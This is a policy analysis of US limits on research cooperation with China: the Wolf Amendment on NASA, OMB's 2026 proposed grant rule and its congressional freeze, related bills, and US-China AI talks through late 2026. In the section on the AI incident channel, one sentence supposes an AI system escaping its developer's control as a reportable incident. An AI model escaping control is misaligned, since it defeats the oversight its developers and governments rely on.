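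The ban probably had a modest chilling effect for most of its existence and has a larger one now. The large effects in the studies followed investigations that threatened people's careers, and NASA's grantees faced few such threats until the fraud warnings of 2026. Ropes & Gray now advises universities to consider reviewing faculty publications going back at least five to ten years, especially where NASA money was involved. Such a review will catch forbidden papers, but it will also make professors explain permitted ones. The result will be hard to measure because other agencies are tightening their rules too. Cowing (2026), in *NASA Clamp Down On China Co-Authorship*, relays a report by the journal *Science* that parts of NIH have also begun to restrict publishing with foreign co-authors.

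### Whether the ban has protected technology

Defenders of the ban seldom name a leak that it stopped, but a prevented leak leaves no record. Their main evidence comes from agencies that have no such ban. *Containment Breach* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China with the House intelligence committee, found about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Department of Energy support and involved Chinese partners. It classed about half of them as work with China's defence research and industrial base. An earlier search had found more than 1,400 papers with Chinese partners and Defense Department funding, about 800 of them involving defence-linked institutions.

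These numbers deserve attention because the Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Jay Tilden, who heads the department's intelligence office, told a House subcommittee the day after the report came out that the department viewed research security "with the utmost gravity" (Tilden, 2025, *Testimony of Jay Tilden*). But a joint paper is evidence of contact, and the count does not show how many papers passed on anything that China could not have read in a journal.

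The committee counted 4,350 Energy Department papers in two years and hundreds of NASA papers in ten, but the gap is weak evidence that the ban works because the two counts used different methods. The NASA figure leaves out papers with authors from third countries, whereas the Energy Department's appears to include them. Many of the Energy Department's papers also acknowledge large laboratory contracts that pay for buildings and equipment as well as research.

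The case studies are more informative. In one, from the House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach*, a scientist at the Carnegie Institution of Washington worked on research funded by the Energy Department. In 2011 he also took up a nine-year appointment at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Hefei, where he led a team studying nitrogen under extreme pressure. He joined a Chinese talent recruitment programme in 2012, and China gave him its highest award for foreign experts in 2015. Chinese news articles later claimed that his team's work would lead to a new generation of nuclear weapons. Such press claims are weak evidence that any weapon exists. The committee also acknowledges it could not confirm whether he was the named recipient of any Energy Department award.

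If Congress had placed the Energy Department under the same ban as NASA in 2011, the scientist would have had to give up one of his positions or conceal it. The ban would not have stopped him from going to Hefei on Chinese money. It would have created more formal separation between his American and Chinese work, but he would still have had the knowledge he gained in Washington.

A second professor, who had worked on Energy Department research, spent 12 years in partnership with the Wuhan University of Technology. The committee quotes a document that it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which credits the partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. Documents that praise a foreign partner tend to exaggerate, but this is the most direct evidence in the report that a collaboration helped China's military. A NASA-style ban would have covered any part of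 the partnership that American grants paid for.

Other examples fall outside any ban of this kind. More than 160 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, later moved to China, where some worked on hypersonic missiles and quieter submarines. The rider does not stop people from changing jobs. It also does not exclude people by citizenship, so it would not have removed the nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals whom the committee counted at the national laboratories in 2025. NASA's separate security measures of September 2025 might have removed them.

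The Stanford professor in the Arizona State case appears in the same report. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*, the two chairmen counted 58 of her papers that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 of them written with the Chinese high-pressure research centre since 2013. An Energy Department ban equivalent to NASA's would have covered those of the 31 that involved no third country. However, NASA's ban did not prevent her from publishing the one NASA paper in the case.

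NASA's record has the same weakness. According to the committee, the University of Delaware professor whose undisclosed Chinese ties led to the 2024 settlement was scientific lead on a project to build China's first low-cost radar satellite of its kind, which can see through cloud. The committee says the timing raises questions about whether his American work contributed to the satellite, but does not show that it did. NASA's rule already excluded him from the grant, but did not keep him off it because NASA did not know about his Chinese post. The rule did help the government recover money years later.

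Some joint papers with NASA support involved institutions that would raise security concerns. In 2023 a researcher at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University published work on fluid dynamics with a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Mechanics, which operates a wind tunnel that reproduces hypersonic flight conditions. The ban treats that work the same way as a 2025 paper, also NASA-supported, written with Chinese astronomers about tides in a distant star and its planet.

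Critics often object that such work is unclassified and appears in open journals. The committee replies that published papers leave out failed experiments, instrument settings and informal advice, and that a partner learns them months before anyone else. This is a good argument, but it applies equally to a US-Chinese project that includes a French member. The committee seems to accept this, because it recommends barring NASA-funded work with any institution on a US restricted list, whether the project is bilateral or multilateral.

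The committee also demands that anyone claiming US gains from joint research prove that those gains were specific and unavailable elsewhere, but it does not hold the ban to a similar standard. It identifies no transfer that the ban prevented, and it traces no Chinese weapon to a NASA-funded paper. The ban has stopped some exchanges, but the geodesy and environmental work that NASA abandoned in 2011 carried little military risk. The evidence for a security benefit is therefore thin, although nobody had really tested what an enforced ban could do until NASA began checking in 2025.

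### China's progress in space since 2011

According to an August 2026 CNN report carried by WTOP, China has a modern space station, Tiangong, and has brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. It intends to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, and NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman has said it will succeed. NASA flew four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 but still has no vehicle to land them.

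China set most of these goals before Wolf wrote his clause, so this record does not by itself show that the ban failed, even if its purpose was to hold China back. China's leaders approved a human spaceflight programme in 1992, with a space station as the last stage, and a robotic lunar programme in 2004 to orbit the Moon, land on it and return samples. China launched its first small orbital laboratory in September 2011, five months after the ban became law, and must have built most of it before the ban.

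The ban also took little away from China. NASA had not been helping with rockets, spacecraft or astronaut training, export controls already covered the relevant hardware, and the partners in the International Space Station had never admitted China. Even without the ban, the United States was unlikely to offer China a partnership. This weakens both the argument a supporter could make, that China would have moved even faster with American help, and the argument a critic could make, that exclusion pushed China to build everything itself.

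Hu and Tang (2024) criticise the law in *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats*, published in a Chinese state newspaper that has an obvious interest in saying American restrictions do not work. They say the law makes cooperation with China illegal, ignoring the certified exception. But they are right that the far-side samples put American scientists in an awkward position, because NASA's 2023 certification did not cover them and NASA-funded researchers would need a new one to apply. Verdict quotes Bill Nelson, then NASA's Administrator, on access to Chinese samples while his lawyers were still studying the conditions: "As of this moment, I don't see a violation." No other country has far-side samples, so the United States risks missing out on material it cannot get elsewhere.

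China has found other partners. In 2021 it agreed with Russia to build a lunar research station, and several smaller countries have since joined. The mission that collected the far-side samples carried instruments from France, Italy and the European Space Agency, and in 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts for a flight to Tiangong. The ban may have made China more eager to recruit partners, but China would have wanted them for prestige anyway. European governments have their own reasons for limiting cooperation with China. The European Space Agency sent astronauts to train there in 2017 but later dropped the idea of sending them to Tiangong.

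There is no sign that the ban changed how China treats its citizens. Liu Xiaobo, the dissident whose case Wolf had raised, died in custody in 2017, and the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang began around the same time. The ban was poorly designed to put pressure on China, because it sets no conditions for lifting it and withholds something China did not badly need. Wolf may not have expected it to change Beijing's behaviour. If he mainly wanted to stop two American agencies from lending their prestige to the Chinese government, it has largely succeeded.

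### Repeal, amendment or stricter enforcement

Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued for repeal at a late 2025 debate held by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the government on space, and George Washington University's Space Policy Institute, according to Payload. He said the arms export rules already protect sensitive technology more effectively, and that a ban on NASA alone is out of touch when American companies such as Apple and Tesla work with China every day. He also thought that small scientific projects could open the way to diplomacy at a tense time, but that the ban rules out such gradual steps because even a minor one requires a major policy change.

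Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, wanted to keep the ban. He rejected comparisons with Cold War cooperation in space because he thought the Soviets valued transparency more than the Chinese do. He said the Chinese military is intertwined with the civilian space programme, including work at leading universities. He also asked whether anyone who went to China would bring their own laptop or phone.

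Hart is right that the ban duplicates export controls for hardware and technical data. But those controls largely exempt basic research meant for publication, and the committee thinks informal know-how escapes through that research. His comparison with Apple is weak, since a company risks its own money and NASA spends the public's. He also overstates the obstacle to small projects, because NASA has certified several without a change of policy. Cheng's question about laptops applies to every American official who visits Beijing, and agencies already issue temporary devices to deal with it. His point about the military is stronger, though it is a better argument for avoiding particular institutions than for banning the whole country.

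The Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, offers a general argument for amending the ban in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. It says that during the early Cold War and the space race the United States protected specific things but kept channels open where the public benefit was clear or where it could learn about its rival's capabilities. It adds that China now produces almost twice the American share of the world's scientific articles, so there is more to learn than when Wolf said the United States had nothing to gain. An amended ban could forbid work with defence-linked institutions in any format and leave astronomers and spacecraft operators free to talk.

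The best reply is that such institutions are hard to identify. According to the committee, a radar laboratory at Xidian University that co-wrote a NASA-supported paper in 2019 has a sign that includes "national defence" in Chinese but not in English. Few university compliance offices have staff who would notice. A ban on the whole country avoids that problem, but NASA's present rule is not simple, and it lets the same laboratory take part when a third country joins the project. Amending the law would probably protect technology better than the current text does, provided the government, rather than each university, drew up the list of institutions.

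*Stop letting China exploit NASA research*, a June 2026 editorial in the Washington Examiner, argues for stricter enforcement. It wants NASA to debar repeat offenders, and it wants Congress to give NASA's research security office its own money and staff and to pass the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced in May. The case for enforcement is that universities signed a promise, many of their researchers ignored it, and the papers that prove it are public and easy to search.

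Ropes & Gray objects that a list of authors does not prove a breach. The NIH study also suggests that investigations can reduce the output of thousands of people who did nothing wrong. NASA could limit that damage by publishing rules for the unclear cases before it punishes anyone, as the committee itself recommends. Moolenaar's bill would redirect enforcement towards riskier partners. It would bar people working on federal awards from doing research with any institution on a US restricted list, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, even on a multilateral project.

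## 2026: the proposal to extend the ban to all federal grants

In the month Moolenaar introduced his bill, the White House proposed a much broader ban that would not need a vote in Congress. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for other agencies, published its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance*. One section would stop federal grant recipients from spending the money on work with China and some other countries, even in projects that also include American allies. Congress froze the whole rule in September, but only until 11 December.

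### The ban in section 200.220

Federal grants follow a common set of rules called the Uniform Guidance, which OMB wrote in 2013 and the agencies have adopted. It covers topics such as allowable costs, audits and reporting. OMB now wants to call it a regulation and rewrite much of it. Most of the changes do not concern foreign countries. Political appointees would review every discretionary award and could not routinely defer to peer reviewers, and grants would not normally pay the fees that journals charge authors. Most of the public argument has been about these parts.

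Section 200.220 would bar grantees, and anyone they pass money to, from using federal funds to support "a bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered country or entity. OMB did not define "collaboration", and "activity" is even vaguer. A joint experiment with a Chinese state laboratory would clearly be covered, and a joint paper probably would be too. It is unclear whether the ban would reach a conference talk in Shanghai or an emailed answer to a question about a dataset.

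The ban applies to research, technical assistance, travel and any indirect costs "allocable to such collaborations". Indirect costs are a university's overhead, such as buildings and administration, part of which the government repays on top of each grant. OMB explained that grantees could still work with covered partners using non-federal money. A university would have to show that the foundation or company funding the Chinese project also covered the project's share of overhead, and foundations often pay less than the full share.

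### Which countries and institutions it covers

The proposal would cover any country that a statute, executive order or other federal law designates in one of three ways. OMB did not list any countries.

The first is as a "foreign adversary", a label that Commerce Department rules apply to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others.

The second is as a "country of particular concern". That phrase comes from a 1998 law on religious freedom, and the State Department's list under that law has for years included Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. If OMB meant that list, a grantee would need an exception to run a clinical trial with a public hospital in Riyadh. OMB may have been thinking of a similar phrase, "foreign country of concern", which a 2022 science law uses for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It did not explain why a country's record on religious freedom should determine whether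 grantees may do research with that country.

The third category is any country "subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defense, or intelligence activities". Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, quotes Cole Donovan of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, who used to work on international science at OSTP and the State Department. Donovan thought this could include allies, and pointed to the Biden administration's limits on semiconductor exports to 17 European Union countries. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would withdraw those limits, so the example is out of date, but the wording would allow a similar result if a new export rule restricted allies. No agency is likely to ban work with Poland on this basis, but university lawyers still have to advise on what the text says.

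A covered entity is one that is owned or controlled by a covered country, acts on its behalf, is affiliated with its military, intelligence or security services, or appears on a federal list as an "entity of particular concern". The last term also comes from a religious freedom law, a 2016 act named after Frank Wolf, under which the State Department has listed armed groups such as the Taliban. OMB refers instead to lists under defence and sanctions laws, so the term's meaning is unclear.

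Chinese public universities would be covered because the state owns them. A private Chinese company that isn't on any list might not be covered, whereas the Wolf Amendment covers every Chinese-owned company. Neither text bases coverage on citizenship, so a Chinese doctoral student at an American university is not a covered entity unless she is acting for her government or one of its institutions.

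### Exceptions and foreign recipients

An agency could allow an exception if a federal statute expressly authorises it, or if the agency's head or a designee decides that the work carries no national security risk and serves the national interest. OMB did not set a deadline for these decisions or say how a scientist would request an exception.

OMB would keep the general clause in the Uniform Guidance that lets agencies make exceptions for individual awards. An agency might try to use that clause to avoid the security test, but most agency lawyers would probably say that the more specific test takes precedence.

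Section 200.202(e) would require research awards to go to organisations formed under American law. A foreign university, whatever its country, could receive one directly only if a statute expressly allowed it or a senior appointee found a compelling interest for the agency's mission, the administration's priorities and the United States. Foreign institutions could still take part as subrecipients or contractors of an American grantee.

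Agencies would also have to apply a "domestic-first framework", which would require a justification for work done abroad or by a foreign entity. The factors include whether the work is necessary to the science, whether it gives access to expertise, facilities or patients not reasonably available at home, and whether American science would benefit. A Canadian laboratory could pass this test as a subrecipient, but section 200.220 would exclude a Chinese state laboratory even if it passed.

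### How it compares with the Wolf Amendment

| | Wolf Amendment | OMB's section 200.220 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Clause in a spending statute | Regulation |
| How long it lasts | One year at a time | Until OMB or Congress changes it |
| Whose spending | NASA and OSTP, including staff time, and NASA's grantees through their award terms | Recipients of grants and similar awards from nearly all agencies |
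| Countries | China only | China and an unnamed group of others |
| Multilateral work | Allowed, except for hosting Chinese officials at NASA sites | Banned if a covered country or entity takes part |
| Who can make an exception | The agency, after consulting the FBI | The agency's head or a designee |
| What the official must find | No risk of transferring sensitive technology or data, and no knowing dealings with officials tied to human rights violations | No national security risk, and a national interest |
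| Notice to Congress | 30 days before the activity | None |

OMB presented its ban as an extension of the Wolf Amendment, but Zhang found little similarity between them except that both restrict international work. OMB's ban would cover many more scientists, but it leaves out government employees, whom the Wolf Amendment does cover at NASA and OSTP. A NOAA scientist could keep working with a Chinese institute, while a university scientist with a NOAA grant could not. The Antideficiency Act binds federal officials, so it would not apply to a grantee who broke the rule. The grantee would instead risk losing the award, having to repay the money or facing a fraud suit.

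OMB's description of the Wolf Amendment is also incomplete. OMB quotes the 2011 version, under which only a later statute could lift the ban, and says the clause has continued to apply in later spending laws. It does not mention the certified exception that Congress added seven months after enacting that version. OMB also presents the clause as its main example of laws that restrict "bilateral or multilateral" activities, although Congress has always limited the ban on cooperation to bilateral work.

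The exception would take fewer steps to obtain, since the official would not have to write to Congress, wait 30 days or consult the FBI. But it would be harder to justify, because the official would have to find that the activity poses no risk to national security, a broader test than whether sensitive technology might leak. Few officials would want to sign such a finding about anything involving China.

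### A physicist at the Large Hadron Collider

Suppose a physicist at a state university in Ohio works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva run by the European laboratory CERN. A National Science Foundation grant pays for part of her salary, two students and their flights. Her experiment has thousands of members from dozens of countries, including scientists from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

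The Wolf Amendment does not affect a scientist whose work is funded by the National Science Foundation, because it does not apply to that agency. If NASA funded her work on a multilateral project that included a Beijing group, she could still take part, but NASA would have to certify any side project with the Beijing group alone to Congress first.

Under OMB's rule the experiment would count as a multilateral collaboration with a covered entity, because the Chinese state owns the Beijing institute. The grant could not pay for her salary, the students or the flights for that work. Avoiding the Chinese members would not help her, because these experiments share their data and publish as a group. China's departure might not help either, because Pakistan is an associate member of CERN and may count as a covered country. The domestic-first test would be easier to meet, because the United States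 has no comparable collider.

Zhang reports that the proposal could cut off grants to American scientists and institutions in the collider programme. An affected scientist could look for private money, which rarely pays for particle physics on this scale, leave the experiment, or ask for an exception. The text seems to allow the foundation's head to make one finding for the whole American part of the programme, and a sensible agency would do that. Thousands of American scientists would then depend on a decision that a later appointee could reverse.

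In its comment to OMB, Stand Up for Science argued that foreign partners would not agree to push out a Chinese member to keep the Americans. This seems right for projects where the United States is one participant among many. It is less clear for projects that depend on American money or equipment, where the rule might give Washington some leverage.

The proposal would not affect money that Congress itself appropriates for a project. Donovan gave the example of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, whose members include China. He said the proposal would affect grants for related work, including work on China's EAST reactor and on JT-60SA, which Japan and Europe built together. Section 200.220 clearly covers work on EAST. Work on JT-60SA would more likely be subject to the domestic-first test, unless a Chinese institution is also involved.

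### OMB's case and the objections

In its explanation of the rule, OMB argued that Congress had already found that this kind of work poses a risk at some agencies, and that a single standard for all agencies would reduce that risk across the government. It also wanted to stop grantees from avoiding existing limits through how they structure funding or assign costs.

The first argument relies on a broad reading of the Wolf Amendment. Congress has never extended that clause to the National Science Foundation, although it funds the foundation in the same division of the same act. The second argument is better, because OMB's rule would close the gap in NASA's rules that lets a third-country co-author make a banned partnership lawful. But the rule would treat a cosmology survey the same as a hypersonics laboratory, and OMB's explanation of the section gives no example of a grant-funded project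 that had harmed national security.

Donovan expected universities to limit their own foreign involvement and ask for federal approval only when they had to, given the measures the administration had already taken against them. The small number of certifications at NASA is consistent with his prediction.

Stand Up for Science also warned that much ordinary university research would need export licences under the ban. American law exempts basic research from most export controls if the results are for open publication and the researchers have not accepted certain restrictions. The group argued that a ban on foreign partners would be such a restriction. This is uncertain, because lawyers usually worry about limits on publishing results or on who may see them, while OMB's ban limits how money is spent. But the government has not ruled the problem out, and a university that wrongly assumed it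 was exempt could face penalties.

Comments were due by 13 July. More than 300 organisations asked OMB to extend the deadline to 27 August. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that OMB received at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical. There seems to be no published count of how many comments supported or opposed the proposal, or of how many mentioned foreign collaboration.

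The scientific societies concentrated on political control of grants. The American Institute of Biological Sciences is typical. Its *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* objects that political appointees could override peer reviewers, that agencies could end active awards when priorities shift, and that the rule would restrict how research reaches the public. It adds that OMB admitted it could not quantify the cost. The foreign ban is not among its main complaints, though its list of things scientists might tell Congress about includes "the collaboration you would have to end".

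### Does OMB have the authority?

In 2011 the executive branch argued that Congress could not restrict the President by banning work with China. The 2026 proposal raises the question of whether the executive branch can impose a similar ban on grantees when Congress has not.

OMB relies mainly on two statutes. One lets its deputy director for management set "financial management policies and requirements" for the executive branch, and the other lets OMB issue "supplementary interpretative guidelines" to promote the consistent and efficient use of grants. Neither passage mentions foreign partners or national security, and a list of countries that scientists may not work with is not financial management in the ordinary sense. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

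The agencies that joined OMB in the proposal have their own powers, which are probably a firmer legal basis for the ban. Congress gives them wide discretion over which research to support, and they already attach many conditions to awards. But that discretion varies between agencies. The National Science Foundation's founding law authorises it to cooperate in international scientific activities, so a court might ask whether a ban on whole countries, even with exceptions, fits that purpose.

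OMB did not give a separate legal defence of section 200.220. Its long defence of its powers concerns another section, on diversity programmes and gender. There it cites Supreme Court rulings that a funding condition must be clear enough for recipients to accept it knowingly, and argues that anyone who dislikes a condition can turn the money down. The foreign ban is weakest on clarity because it does not define which countries are covered, though OMB could fix this by publishing a list.

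Inside Higher Ed expects a legal challenge if OMB issues the final rule. The challenge would have obvious plaintiffs, unlike the 2011 dispute, because a university that lost a grant could show an injury.

### How Congress froze the rule

OMB wanted the rule to take effect by 1 October, the first day of the new fiscal year. Congress needed to pass a stopgap spending law by the same date, and opponents used that legislation to fight the rule.

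In July the House passed a stopgap that did not mention the rule. The Senate then wrote its own version, and the text dated 2 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), included the freeze as section 157. The Senate passed its version by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). On 31 August, 105 national organisations urged House appropriators to accept the Senate version, according to AIBS's *105 Organizations Urge House to Pass Continuing Resolution Blocking OMB Grant Rule* (2026). The House passed it the next day by 370 to 48, with 19 Republicans and 29 Democrats against, according to a trade association's summary, ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

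As with the Wolf Amendment, votes on a whole spending bill are weak evidence of support for one clause. House Republicans' acceptance of a freeze they had left out in July is better evidence. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, said the bill had "no poison pills and no partisan riders", and added that he did not agree with everything in it. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, praised the freeze because the rule would put political appointees in charge of nearly all federal funding. She did not mention foreign collaboration.

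Section 157 is a rider that bars the rule directly, without using the "none of the funds" formula. Until 11 December, a rule arising from the May proposal, "or a substantially similar rule, shall not be issued or finalized". A final version issued before the bill became law would have had no force until the same date. The clause does not stop OMB from working on the rule. OMB held consultation sessions with tribal governments on 9 and 10 November, and said it would consider what it heard before taking final action, according to Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026).

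It is less clear whether the freeze binds other agencies. Inside Higher Ed reports that on 5 November more than 100 organisations, including state and local governments, universities and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Congress that agencies were copying the frozen rule. Their letter said that the National Science Foundation and the Education Department had proposed similar rules, and that NASA and the Departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development had sought to put parts of the frozen rule into their grant policies. Section 157 does not name OMB, so an agency's own rule could count as "substantially similar", but a change to its standard award terms might not be a rule.

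AIBS reports that the National Science Foundation has since dropped the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. AIBS wants Congress to state that the freeze covers agencies too. Inside Higher Ed's account of the letter covers political review and cancelled grants, but not whether any agency has copied the foreign ban.

### The position in early December 2026

In early December the freeze was still in force and had about a week left. Congress had enacted none of the twelve spending bills for the year. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes another stopgap as apparently inevitable, with no agreement on its terms. The main obstacle was money for the war in Iran. DeLauro preferred an extension to February. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB had asked for one to 31 March.

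Section 157 has its own expiry date, so a new stopgap would extend the freeze only if Congress also changed that date. If Congress left the date unchanged, or if funding lapsed on 12 December, OMB could issue the final rule once it had dealt with the 164,000 comments.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, which will strengthen opponents of the rule. Congress could pass a resolution to overturn a final rule, but the President could veto it. He would find it harder to reject a clause in a spending bill he needs, so AIBS wants the freeze in the full-year acts as well as the next stopgap.

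### The bills on funded research

Moolenaar has sponsored two bills that would put limits on grantees into permanent law. The harsher one, the SAFE Research Act of 2025, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked in the previous five years, including on joint papers, with institutions tied to China or another hostile state. It would have punished scientists for past lawful work, however it was funded, whereas OMB's rule would control only what they do with federal money. The House included the act in the annual defence authorisation bill it passed in September 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

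The Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, the May 2026 bill about partners on US restricted lists, is narrower and would apply only while a researcher holds a federal award. The physicist in Ohio could stay at the collider as long as none of her partners was on a list. The lists would also give her university something definite to check, unlike OMB's definitions. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill.

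Both bills expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Either is most likely to pass as part of the defence authorisation bill for 2027, which Congress had not finished by early December. In the next Congress, Moolenaar will lose his chairmanship, because the majority party chairs the committees, and he would have to reintroduce the legislation as a member of the minority.

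## 2024 to 2026: official contacts on AI and the limits already on them

OMB's rule and Moolenaar's two bills would restrict scientists who take federal money. Contacts between the two governments on AI depend instead on officials, and few laws now stop American officials from discussing AI with China. Since May 2024 those contacts have produced statements of principle, a dialogue and a promise to warn each other about incidents, but neither government has made public any joint technical work.

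### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The only session under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side.

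Before the session, US officials told reporters that the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint work on advanced research, and that American limits on technology exports were not negotiable. The administration that started the talks had therefore already ruled out most of what the Wolf Amendment forbids NASA and OSTP to do. Afterwards the US government said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese government said it had protested against American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

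Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a Pacific economic summit, and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States had already adopted the nuclear principle as policy in 2022, so the new element was China's public agreement. The leaders did not set up a way to check whether either side kept to the principle.

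The two governments also dealt with each other on AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Wolf Amendment would not have barred OSTP from this work, because the work was multilateral.

### The talks of 2026

The Geneva dialogue apparently did not resume in President Trump's first year back in office. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). There the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials argued for the talks on the grounds that Washington would learn about China's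 advances in AI, the risks it faces and its weaknesses. This argument from self-interest would hold even if the talks never led to an agreement.

In the next known contact, Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and complained about distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. They warned that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual property theft. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the meetings, cited in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese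 models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

Little came of the Chengdu meetings. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert, large-scale distillation, and in September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of it.

Bessent also became the main American negotiator on AI. On 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit, he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on common goals and threats. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, the United States also proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Greer said that export controls were not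 on the agenda for the AI discussion.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington that week, and each government published its own list of results. The American list, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the new body the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. Otherwise the two texts nearly match. The dialogue will cover the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and the governments will set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Xinhua adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

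Neither text defines "incident" in its passages on the channel or names the office that would take the call. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would presumably count. It is less clear whether a government would report a cyberattack that criminals carried out with one of its companies' models, or an accident inside its own military. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

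Bessent gave the fullest description of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went beyond what US officials had been willing to discuss in Geneva. Testing models is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but in the speech as Reuters reported it, Bessent did not say which agency would take part in the exchange.

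Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Xinhua's account of the meeting. According to that account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control.

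The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. On its face, this is much wider than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limit on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

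Centrum.cz also asks what would count as human involvement, since a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the Shenzhen understanding rests on one participant's report of a conversation. The Lima statement is narrower, but it is better evidence of what China has accepted.

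Trump said at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November or the leaders' meeting replaced it. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that the two countries' trade truce now runs to 10 January 2027. Since the trade negotiators also handle AI, a collapse of the truce could easily interrupt the AI talks.

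### Which agencies could work with China, and who pays them

In 2024 the NSC and the State Department represented the United States in the talks. In 2026 the Treasury handled most of them, with help from Commerce and the Trade Representative, and it is unclear from public accounts whether OSTP or CAISI took part. Which agencies take part affects Congress's power over the talks, because the agencies are funded by several different spending bills.

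| Body | What it could do with China on AI | Yearly spending bill | Existing limit on its contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Negotiate, and run the dialogue day to day | National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs | No general bar on talks |
| NSC staff | Set the American position and join talks | Financial Services and General Government | No general bar on talks |
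| Treasury | Lead talks, as in 2026 | Financial Services and General Government | No general bar on talks |
| OSTP | Advise the President and join talks on science or AI policy | Commerce, Justice, Science | Wolf Amendment |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Compare methods for testing models, and work on standards | Commerce, Justice, Science | Quarterly reports on staff travel to China |
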